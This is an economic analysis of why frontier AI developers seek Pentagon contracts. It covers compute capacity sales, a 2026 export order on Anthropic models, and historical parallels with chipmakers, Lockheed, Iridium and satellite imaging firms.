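Selling a licence doesn't change a developer's compute commitments. The developer spends part of the revenue on answering the customer's questions and the rest on research and staff.

Selling capacity reduces the fixed bill directly. Suppose a company owes $10 billion a year for data centres and rents a fifth of them to the Pentagon for $2 billion a year, which the Pentagon must pay whether or not it uses the machines. The company then needs only $8 billion from its other customers, and because it knows this several years ahead, it can borrow more easily. To cover the same $2 billion with licences, at Anthropic's 85% margin, it would need about $2.4 billion a year in sales, more than three times what the Pentagon would pay for $20-a-month subscriptions for all three million of its people. A capacity contract of this size would make the Pentagon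 an anchor customer, which no model licence comes close to doing.

Only companies with spare computing capacity can sell it, though, and SpaceX is the clearest example among the parents of frontier developers. *Musk's SpaceX in talks to provide computing power to the Pentagon* (Reuters, July 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that SpaceX was discussing selling the Pentagon billions of dollars' worth of data-centre capacity to run AI models. The report warned that the talks could fail, and no announcement of a deal appears to have followed. SpaceX now owns xAI, so the group that offered its model to federal agencies for 42 cents also hoped to sell the government much more expensive computing capacity.

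Even a Pentagon deal worth billions might not change SpaceX's position much. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing under an agreement that runs to mid-2029, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Пентагон планує купити у SpaceX потужності для ШІ на кілька мільярдів доларів* (InternetUA, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, so SpaceX collects about $26 billion a year from two of its AI rivals. A Pentagon deal worth $3 billion over three years would add about 4% to that. It would also be worth two and a half times as much per year as the combined ceilings of the four 2025 agreements.

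The AI Arsenal would help developers less than its size suggests, because the government would own the data centres and most of the money would go to chipmakers and construction companies. A developer could still license its model to run there, and nearly all of the fee would be profit because the government would pay for the chips and electricity. The developer's commitments to its own cloud suppliers would not change. Members of Congress are also wary of data centres on military land, and the House version of the defence spending bill requires scrutiny of any proposed for military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

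Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute, so for now they are competing with the Pentagon for it. Anthropic already pays a premium for capacity it rents at short notice, and a large new government buyer would push those prices up. The Pentagon's demand would help them only if they had committed to more compute than their customers wanted and their contracts let them resell the surplus.

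## If the revenue is small, why would a developer still want the customer?

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon could have brought in at most about 0.3% of the company's revenue at its sales pace in the first half of 2026. The fee alone is a poor reason to want such a customer. A company with large fixed costs might still value the relationship if it made borrowing cheaper, led to bigger sales later or kept the government friendly. The evidence is strongest for keeping the government friendly.

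### Income that lenders can count on

Lenders who finance a data centre want to know that customers will still be paying to use it in five years. Dubach's case for government income rests partly on the length of the contracts. About 56% of the Pentagon's contract dollars go through agreements that run for five years, with options to extend.

However, these agreements leave the orders for later, and lenders can't rely on orders that haven't been placed. Dubach's best example of steady income is the Pentagon's main cloud contract, under which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle received more than $3.9 billion in orders within three years, an average of about $325 million a year each. But the Pentagon was buying cloud services, which these four companies sell from their own data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs.

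On 27 February 2026, less than eight months after Anthropic won its award, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. This counts against Dubach's claim that government income is also politically protected. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, venture capitalists long avoided start-ups with deep government ties, except in biotech, because they found politics and procurement too volatile. Many have dropped that rule in recent years, but their earlier caution suggests that some investors in AI developers would see a defence customer as an extra risk.

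### A place in line for later budgets

A developer might accept a small contract now because it expects large ones later. Dubach reports that the Pentagon's AI budget was $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, and that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for 2026. Dubach calls this a roughly sevenfold increase, which probably overstates the growth in AI spending because the second figure also covers autonomous systems such as drones.

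OpenAI has prepared for more defence work. It appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, to its board, and it has advertised for defence sales directors with top secret clearance. The advertised sales targets start at about $2 million a year. Fifty directors each selling that much would bring in $100 million a year, about 0.25% of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter pace. OpenAI may expect much more from defence in the long run, but its hiring does not suggest that it expects large sums soon.

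Dubach thinks the developers are following Palantir, whose government customers paid for its products and proved that they worked before many business customers arrived. Governments supplied 58.2% of Palantir's revenue in 2021 and 53.7% in 2025. Dubach estimates the share at 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic. He puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, and 2% of that would be $280 million, nearly three times the most its Pentagon agreement could pay in a year. Either the estimate includes a lot of sales to other agencies and through resellers, or it is too high. Anthropic and OpenAI built up their commercial sales first, so they have less need for a military buyer to vouch for their products.

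Demand from national security agencies may well grow. In June 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that the White House had directed them to deploy commercial AI models faster. But the agencies need funding to do so, and Congress has not provided the largest sums the Pentagon has requested.

### Staff and systems that are hard to replace

Classified work has high entry costs, partly because cleared staff are scarce. Dubach reports that the highest clearance, with a polygraph test, can take up to a year to get. About 4.2 million Americans hold an active clearance, but an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 jobs that require one are unfilled. The developer also needs separate hiring, buildings and security procedures. Dubach argues that the first developer to put all this in place will have an advantage that rivals can't quickly match, and that replacing a supplier inside classified systems is almost prohibitively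 expensive.

By mid-June 2026, about three and a half months after breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. Within hours of the break, OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the classified network. The Pentagon had good reason to make the change look easy, and the remaining workflows may have included the hardest work. The NSA kept using one of Anthropic's models, which suggests that some tasks had no ready substitute. Still, if the Pentagon could replace most of Anthropic's work in a few months, it was not locked in.

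Clearances therefore seem to protect the few approved developers from newcomers more than from one another. The Pentagon also announced that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider, which weakens each provider's bargaining position. When soldiers use a model through Palantir's software, Palantir can probably replace it with another fairly easily, so Palantir has more of the advantage than the developer does. Cleared staff and secure buildings also add to the developer's fixed costs.

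### Permits, power and export licences

Governments control much of what a developer needs to build and use its compute. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI asked for faster permits and environmental reviews, according to *OpenAI asked Trump administration to expand Chips Act tax credit*. It also asked for direct funding for the transformers, cables and other equipment that connect data centres to the grid, which it thought could cut delivery times from years to months (SiliconANGLE (2025)). A July 2025 executive order on data-centre permits directed agencies to make sites on federal land available.

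The Trump administration has traded such permissions for things it wants. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government part of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. Officials can also threaten a developer's suppliers. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. Axios pointed out that, taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic.

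### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public. Three days later it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

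Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In this case, somebody had asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws Fable found were minor and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. Roytburg cites reports that the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors and a seller of competing models.

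The order relied on a new interpretation of export law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that, under three official opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, using software over the internet did not count as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

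Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the limits on Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had been in force for 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

It is hard to know whether Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon played any part in this. The government cited national security, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. But Hegseth used the moment to boast that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever". His hostility doesn't show that he influenced Lutnick.

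OpenAI's experience suggests that working with the Pentagon does not exempt a developer from government limits on releasing its models. OpenAI had signed a classified agreement in February, yet in late June it too had to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. But OpenAI had shown officials the model in advance and could plan a limited launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Good relations with the government may have made the process gentler for OpenAI. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, which would have made any developer more careful.

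### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic later listed government hostility among the risks in its October 2026 prospectus. It warned that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", a line that Axios reported and Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively or treat it worse in government contracts. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that the company also mentioned "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", and counts 219 Anthropic workers approved for H-1B skilled-worker visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Nolan adds that the company listed nationalisation among its political risks.

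In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February ban and the Pentagon's designation, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that measures like the June order could recur.

Companies use this part of a prospectus to list anything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. Anthropic also seems willing to bear the risk. It told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy and expected to continue. Axios, as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), concluded that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Anthropic's apparent refusal to soften its tone before the share sale suggests that the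 need for goodwill does not make every developer with large compute bills give in.

### Hope of a rescue

A developer with more commitments than revenue might also hope that the government would step in if it could not pay. This idea became a public controversy on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Friar answered "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips.

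A guarantee would mean that taxpayers repaid the lenders if the borrower could not. Lenders charge more for data centres because nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful, and Friar thought a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). OpenAI's partners, including the cloud companies Oracle and CoreWeave, have borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, according to a January letter to OpenAI from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Cutting the interest rate on that debt by one percentage point would save almost $1 billion a year, about five times the ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement.

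Friar withdrew the remark the same evening, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, and other officials said there were no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

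Warren was not satisfied with these denials. She argued that Altman had turned down help for OpenAI's own data centres but left open support for the whole industry, from which OpenAI would gain a great deal. OpenAI's October letter had asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand American manufacturing, including the grid equipment that data centres need. It had also asked Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

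One of these requests does connect public support to national security. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators wrote that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries the country needs for its defence. A Pentagon supplier might find it easier to argue that it belongs to such an industry. In 1971, Washington rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed, a defence supplier, by guaranteeing loans to it. But there is no evidence that OpenAI sought military customers for this reason. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) rejects the comparison with rescued banks, arguing that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and that no technology company is too big to fail.

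The discussion has since moved from loans to shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake in AI companies before Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger one in June 2026. Sanders' bill would take 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares, with other developers doing the same. Tom's Hardware noted that this came days after the government had delayed GPT-5.6, and that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining.

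Friar's guarantee would have moved risk from lenders to taxpayers. The share proposal would bring OpenAI no cash, since the company would donate the shares to the public, according to The Next Web (2026). At the $840 billion valuation Dubach gives for early 2026, a 5% stake would be worth $42 billion, or 210 times the ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement. OpenAI presents the idea as a way to share AI's benefits with the public, and that may be its whole purpose. But a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if the company failed or could not release its models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release.

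### A worked example

A simple model shows how the government's goodwill could be worth more than its contracts. Suppose a developer owes 100 a year for compute and other fixed costs, and its commercial revenue is normally distributed with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20.

The developer falls short if revenue is under 100, which is one standard deviation below what it expects. If revenue follows a bell curve, the chance of that is 15.9%. The table shows the chance in three other situations.

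| Situation | Expected revenue | Chance of falling short of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence customer | 120 | 15.9% |
| Pentagon software contract worth 0.4 | 120.4 | 15.4% |
| Pentagon rents spare compute for 10 | 130 | 6.7% |
| Official hostility costs the developer 20 in commercial revenue | 100 | 50% |

A software contract worth 0.4 is about 0.3% of revenue, similar to the most that the Pentagon agreement could have added to Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026. It lowers the chance of a shortfall by only half a percentage point. Renting out spare compute lowers it much more, as in the earlier comparison of capacity with licences. Official hostility raises the chance by 34 points, because expected revenue then only just matches the bill. On these numbers, if taking the software contract made hostility even 1.4 percentage points less likely, that would reduce the risk of a shortfall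 as much as the contract's revenue does.

A loss of 20 is a sixth of the developer's revenue, and Anthropic does not seem to have lost nearly that much. Its revenue grew 47% in the quarter after the June order, although it might have grown faster without the dispute. A milder order that stopped all of the developer's sales for 18 days would cost it about 6 and raise the chance of a shortfall to about 24%, which is still a much bigger effect than the contract's. Anthropic lost less than this in June because customers could still use its older models.

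The developer in the model also has no savings. With 40 in the bank, its chance of falling short would be only 0.13%, or 2.3% if the government were hostile. Anthropic's cash and credit cover about two years of commitments, so it could stay on bad terms with the government for longer than the example suggests. The example also fits OpenAI badly, because OpenAI already spends far more than it earns and depends on investors to cover the difference. Official hostility would hurt it mainly by frightening those investors.

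Some of the other assumptions matter less. The model counts every dollar of lost sales as a full dollar of loss, but a developer with fewer customers also spends less on serving them. At Anthropic's margin of 85%, losing 20 in sales would cost 17, and the chance of a shortfall would fall from 50% to 44%. A bell curve probably understates the risk of a sudden collapse, since many AI customers might cut spending at the same time. That would make a steady military buyer more valuable than the table shows, if it bought enough to matter.

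Whether a contract protects a developer from government hostility is much less certain. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon when the administration turned against it, and the dispute was over the terms of that work. A defence contract can therefore create the risk it is supposed to reduce, because a developer that had never sold to the military would have had no such terms to argue about.

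## What happened in earlier capital-intensive dual-use industries?

The makers of integrated circuits, airliners, satellite phones and satellite images all sold to the US military, and all had to spend heavily before they knew how many civilian customers they would get. AI developers have had sizeable defence contracts for only about two years, while the records of these older industries go back decades. Those records can help test the common expectation that an industry comes to depend more on the state when civilian demand is weak and less when it booms.

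### Integrated circuits

In 1962, integrated circuits, or chips, cost too much for almost any civilian product, and the US government bought all that American firms made. Its share fell to 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968. These figures include purchases for NASA, so the military share was lower.

The economist John Tilton reports in his 1971 book on the industry, a standard source for these figures, that total sales rose from about $4 million in 1962 to $312 million in 1968, while government purchases rose from $4 million to $115 million. Government spending therefore grew almost thirtyfold, even though the government's share of sales fell by nearly two-thirds. Chipmakers kept their military customer and found others, mainly computer makers, whose orders grew faster.

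Early government orders helped create that civilian market. Most chips in early batches failed, and firms learned to make better ones only by making a lot of them. Buyers for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo spacecraft needed small, light electronics and could pay high prices while the firms learned. The average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to about $2.30 in 1968, by which time ordinary manufacturers could afford chips. The government was fully an anchor customer, although fixed costs were small by today's standards, perhaps a few million dollars for a plant.

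The government also paid for much of the research. By 1953, the US Army's Signal Corps was funding half of the transistor work at Bell Labs, the laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. By one estimate, public money covered 40% to 45% of the semiconductor industry's research between the late 1950s and the early 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* credits the federal government with a central role in creating the industry. According to the economist David Mowery, defence and other federal research money also paid to train many of its scientists and engineers.

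Antitrust policy also mattered. A 1956 settlement made AT&T license its transistor patents without charge, which Dubach says gave Texas Instruments and Fairchild access to the core technology. With defence spending alone, that technology might have stayed with AT&T.

The government got a supply of reliable chips but soon had very little influence over the firms that made them. By the late 1970s it bought roughly a tenth of the industry's output, and chipmakers designed their products for commercial buyers. In 1980 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits research programme, largely because the commercial market was not producing the chips it wanted.

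### Lockheed and Boeing

Lockheed was already a large military supplier when it tried to return to airliners in the late 1960s with the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body jet. It was also losing money on military work, above all on the C-5 transport plane. In February 1971 Rolls-Royce, which made the TriStar's engines, went bankrupt, and Lockheed could not get enough new credit to keep operating. That August Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to the company, in a bill that passed the Senate by one vote.

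Lockheed repaid the loans, and the Treasury profited from the fees it charged for the guarantee. But a loan guarantee doesn't bring in customers. Lockheed sold 250 TriStars, about half of what it needed to break even, and stopped making airliners in the early 1980s. Government contracts now supply 92.5% of its revenue, according to Dubach, and the F-35 fighter alone supplies 26%.

Lockheed seems to have become so dependent on defence money because its civilian airliner, the TriStar, failed. Losses on the C-5, a military contract, had left the company with less money to survive that failure. Dubach instead presents Lockheed as an example of defence money gradually taking over a company.

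Military suppliers also faced a crisis when the Cold War ended. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, told the heads of the main defence companies at a dinner that the shrinking budget could not support them all. One guest named the dinner the Last Supper. Within four years, by Dubach's count, mergers had reduced 51 prime contractors (companies that contract directly with the Pentagon) to five.

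Companies with strong civilian sales could leave defence instead. Texas Instruments, which had a large commercial chip business, sold its defence unit to Raytheon and concentrated on chips. Lockheed, which no longer had any airliners to sell, merged with Martin Marietta and became more of a defence company. Because of the consolidation, the Pentagon now has only a few suppliers to choose from for a new fighter or missile.

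Boeing, which makes both airliners and weapons, brought in $23.9 billion from defence in 2024, or 35.8% of its revenue. The same defence sales would have made up only 24% of its revenue in 2018, when the total was about $101 billion and regulators had not yet grounded the 737 MAX. Much of the apparent shift towards defence comes from a fall in airliner sales.

Dubach traces the 737 MAX's problems to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, a big military supplier. He writes that financial discipline came ahead of engineering judgement after the merger. This is weak evidence about the effect of military customers, because McDonnell Douglas also made airliners, and companies that have never sold to a military also put costs before engineering.

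### Iridium

Iridium is the best test of what an anchor customer can do, because the Pentagon bought from it before and after it went bankrupt. The company, backed mainly by the electronics maker Motorola, put 66 satellites into low orbit so that people could make calls from a handset anywhere on Earth. FlightGlobal puts the cost of the system at $5.5 billion.

Iridium began commercial service in November 1998. American customers paid $70 a month plus $4 to $8 a minute for worldwide service, according to a teaching case from New York University's Stern School of Business. By the summer of 1999 only 55,000 people had signed up. Their monthly fees came to about $46 million a year before call charges, and Iridium's total income did not cover the interest on its debt. It filed for bankruptcy in August 1999.

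The Pentagon had become a customer just before this, in April 1999, when it awarded Motorola a $219 million contract for Iridium handsets, pagers and airtime (Nextgov, *DOD out millions with Iridium*, 2000). It also built a secure gateway in Hawaii to connect calls to military networks. The Pentagon had bought about 800 handsets at up to $3,000 each, which Jackson (2000), in *Iridium halts service; feds seek alternatives*, describes as "very expensive paperweights" once the service shut down in March 2000. The contract was worth about 4% of the system's cost, far too little to save the company.

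Nine months later, a much smaller contract was enough. Investors led by Dan Colussy, a former president of Pan American World Airways, bought the satellites for $25 million, according to the Clinton Library. (FlightGlobal reports $6.5 million, which may be only the upfront payment.) In December 2000 the Pentagon agreed to pay the new company $72 million over two years for unlimited airtime for 20,000 government users. Options could extend the contract to December 2007 and raise its value to $252 million, according to a Department of Defense press release.

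The new Iridium had the same satellites and main customer as the old company, but did not carry its debt. The new owners had paid less than half a cent for each dollar the system had cost to build, and the Pentagon's first two years of payments were worth almost three times the purchase price. With that contract, the company told FlightGlobal, it needed only 40,000 more subscribers to break even, whereas the old Iridium had failed with 55,000.

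The Pentagon did not overpay. If it used all 20,000 places, it paid $150 a month per user, which is what an ordinary customer would have paid for ten to twenty minutes of calls. It got phone service with complete global coverage while its own satellite system was congested. It also avoided bringing the satellites down early, which officials thought might cause "widespread anxiety", according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000).

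The Pentagon remained a customer and gave Iridium further airtime contracts without competitive bidding, according to Defense Industry Daily. But Iridium's civilian business eventually outgrew its Pentagon business. The seven-year airtime contract from 2019 was worth $738.5 million, or about $105 million a year, while Iridium's total revenue reached about $830 million in 2024. By then the Pentagon, which had kept Iridium in business, provided about an eighth of its revenue, excluding separate engineering work for the government.

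### Satellite images

Satellite imagery companies have had a harder time finding civilian buyers. A high-resolution satellite costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and armies and intelligence agencies need its images regularly, but few businesses do.

In 2010 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses images for the Pentagon and the intelligence services, signed ten-year contracts with GeoEye and DigitalGlobe, the two American companies then selling the sharpest satellite images. The contracts, part of a programme called EnhancedView, were worth up to $3.8 billion for GeoEye and about $3.5 billion for DigitalGlobe. The NGA also agreed to pay part of the cost of GeoEye's next satellite. The state was financing capacity that the companies could also use to serve other customers.

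The ten-year contract depended on yearly renewals. In 2012, with budgets falling, the NGA told GeoEye that it would not renew its part in full. Within weeks GeoEye agreed to merge with DigitalGlobe, and the combined company put GeoEye's unfinished satellite into storage and did not launch it until 2016. The budget decision cut the number of American suppliers of the sharpest images from two to one. DigitalGlobe later became part of Maxar, now called Vantor. For AI developers attracted to long defence contracts, this is the most discouraging of the precedents, because GeoEye's contract looked firm enough to justify building a satellite but lasted only two years.

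Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, took a different approach, using more than two hundred small satellites to photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Its customers include commodity traders, insurers and newspapers, but most of its revenue comes from defence and intelligence. Planet's *Delivered Record Quarterly Revenue of $94 Million, up 42% YoY* gives total revenue for February to April 2026, and Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* puts commercial sales at $17 million and sales to civil government at $16 million. That leaves about $61 million, or 65% of revenue, from defence and intelligence customers, some of them outside the United States.

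### Who may see the pictures

American law gives the government unusual power over satellite imaging companies. Since 1992, every US company that operates an imaging satellite has needed a government licence, which lets the government order it to withhold images for national security reasons. This power is known as shutter control. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the government has never formally used it.

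The US government has found other ways to limit access to commercial satellite images. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the NGA's predecessor bought exclusive rights to all images of the country from Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could photograph it in fine detail. The satellite-tracking site KeepTrack puts the initial price at about $1.9 million. Congress had already limited how sharp American companies' pictures of Israel could be in the 1996 Kyl-Bingaman Amendment. New Space Economy's *Censorship and Commercial Earth Observation* (2026) explains that delay can matter as much as sharpness, since a picture of a moving army loses most of its military value in a few days.

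The war with Iran brought the widest limits so far. On 6 March 2026, a week after the war began, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. It soon lengthened the delay to fourteen days and extended it to images of Iran. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that Planet told customers on 4 April that the government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images of the region indefinitely, and that Planet would comply. The restriction applied retroactively from 9 March. Planet would release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

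Officials feared that Iran would use the images to choose targets among American bases. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, and several outlets reported that Iran was getting targeting data from Russia and images from China. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and that an indefinite ban might have more to do with embarrassment. In the first days of the war, commercial images had helped reporters show that American forces probably carried out a strike on an elementary school that killed 175 people, which the Pentagon at first disputed.

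The ban also made the damage to American bases harder to check. The Washington Post eventually counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. The newspaper had to work from 128 images that Iranian state-linked media had published, and it checked 109 of them against pictures from a European civil satellite programme (Kelevitch 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*).

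Planet began lifting the ban in early July (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026) and reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March (Kener, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, 2026). By late November it had restored access to imagery of only part of the region. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), drawing on a New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, adds that the limits had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, far from most American troops.

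Ballinger thinks that companies take such requests seriously because the US government is their largest customer. That is plausible, given Planet's sales, but the evidence does not show whether companies comply because the government buys from them or because it regulates them. A company that sold nothing to the Pentagon would still need a government licence and would know that a request could become an order. Vantor, which works closely with the government, said that nobody had contacted it and that it was following its own long-standing policy for conflicts. American influence also reached beyond American companies. According to Kelevitch, by July Finnish export controls had delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman after a formal diplomatic protest from Washington. The Ikonos deal is the one clear case in which the government restricted access to images by buying them.

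None of this shows that governments must choose between buying images and letting the public see them. *Eyes Wide Open*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, recommends that Washington buy more commercial images and also keep the rules that let companies sell world-leading ones. Problems arise when a war gives officials a reason both to obtain images and to keep the public from seeing them.

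The limits may also push customers away. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped showing. Gulf governments have been looking for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off, though Kelevitch argues that they have mostly exchanged dependence on America for dependence on Finland, China and Turkey. If foreign and commercial buyers leave, an image company will rely more on the government that imposed the limits. Planet's figures do not show this yet, as its commercial revenue rose 20% in the quarter that included the start of the ban.

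### What defence money does to private research

Companies can receive public money through research funding as well as military sales. A long-running worry is that public research funding replaces what companies would have spent anyway. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested this with data on industries across the wealthy countries of the OECD and on individual French firms. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The paper therefore used changes in defence research that could be predicted from a country's overall military research effort, which responds more to wars and international tension than to any one industry's prospects.

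They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm raised privately funded research by 5% to 6%. Productivity also rose, as did private research in the same industry abroad. An earlier version of the paper, summarised in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), had put the effect of defence research at 4.3%. The result is fairly robust for an average industry, but the 10% is relative to existing government funding, which for frontier AI is tiny beside the developers' own research budgets.

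The finding also complicates the idea that developers turn to defence to relieve their compute bills. If a developer behaved like the firms in the study, defence research money would lead it to spend more of its own money on research, and it would then need more capital.

Dubach argues that defence work also narrows the subject of research, and guesses that Lockheed's research now goes almost entirely to secret weapons that will be of little use to civilians for years. Moretti and his co-authors did not measure whether research narrows in this way, but Robin Cowan and Dominique Foray give a reason to expect it in a 1995 article on dual technologies. They argue that military research helps civilian firms most while a technology is young, because much of what anyone learns at that stage is general. As the technology matures, military and civilian users want different things, and less of what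 is learned for one is useful to the other.

*Beyond Spinoff* (1992), by John Alic and four co-authors, including the future defence secretary Ashton Carter, is more sceptical still. It argues that civilian benefits do not follow automatically from military research, because adapting a military product for civilian buyers takes money and effort, and that commercial industry had already taken the lead in fields such as electronics. The Pentagon increasingly had to find ways to use products that companies made for other customers.

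### Does dependence follow weak civilian demand?

| Industry | Fixed cost | Civilian demand | What the state provided | What the state got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, 1960s | A few million dollars for a plant | Almost none in 1962, booming by 1968 | All sales in 1962, 37% in 1968, and much of the research money | Chips for missiles and spacecraft, but little later influence |
| Lockheed's TriStar, 1971 | A new wide-body airliner | About half the sales it needed | A guarantee for $250 million of loans | A surviving military supplier, and fees |
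| Iridium, 1998–2000 | $5.5 billion | 55,000 customers | $36 million a year after the bankruptcy | Global calls for 20,000 users |
| Satellite images, since 2010 | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a high-resolution satellite | Small, about 18% of Planet's sales | Long contracts and most of the revenue | Images, and limits on who else saw them |

Most of these cases fit the pattern. Chipmakers outgrew their dependence on government customers, and Iridium did so more slowly. Lockheed and the image companies did not find enough civilian buyers and still rely on the government.

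Planet's commercial sales are growing quickly, but its dependence on defence customers is growing too, because its defence sales grew by 65% in the same quarter. Dependence fades only if civilian demand grows faster than military demand, and a war can make military demand grow faster even when a company's commercial sales are growing well.

Companies with weak civilian demand do not always come to depend on the state, either. Globalstar, Iridium's closest rival, went bankrupt in 2002, and private investors rescued it without a comparable Pentagon contract. Its satellites could connect a call only when they were within reach of a ground station, so they were less useful to an army in a remote place. The military has to want the product and lack a good substitute for it. There must also be many failed companies that no government wanted, and people who write about the state's role in technology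 have little reason to mention them. Four well-known cases can therefore show how companies come to depend on the state, but not how often this happens.

### How far AI fits

Frontier AI most resembles the chip industry after 1965, because its sales are growing fast and the government is a small customer among many. Anthropic's customers already cover nearly all of its costs. If this comparison holds, defence should remain a minor source of income for as long as businesses keep buying.

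Chipmakers sold first to the government, whose orders lowered prices until others could buy. AI developers sold to the public first and brought in the Pentagon later, so the Pentagon has had much less chance to shape the product from the start. *Beyond Spinoff* described this situation. A buyer that arrives late and spends little has little influence through its purchases, and it may turn to other kinds of pressure.

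OpenAI covers only about half of its costs, and if investors lost confidence, its position would be closer to Lockheed's in 1971. Governments might then feel the bailout pressure that Bego describes, but she thinks a crash could equally shift attention to cheaper open-source models, in which case officials might decide they did not need the expensive companies at all.

Iridium shows how a rescue might work, but Anthropic's commitments are far larger. Iridium's two-year, $72 million contract was worth about 1.3% of what its satellites had cost. A contract worth the same share of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments would be nearly $12 billion, about sixty times the ceiling of the company's 2025 Pentagon agreement. As with Iridium, a contract of ordinary size could help rescue the company only after a bankruptcy had cleared most of its commitments, leaving cloud companies and chip suppliers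 with the losses.

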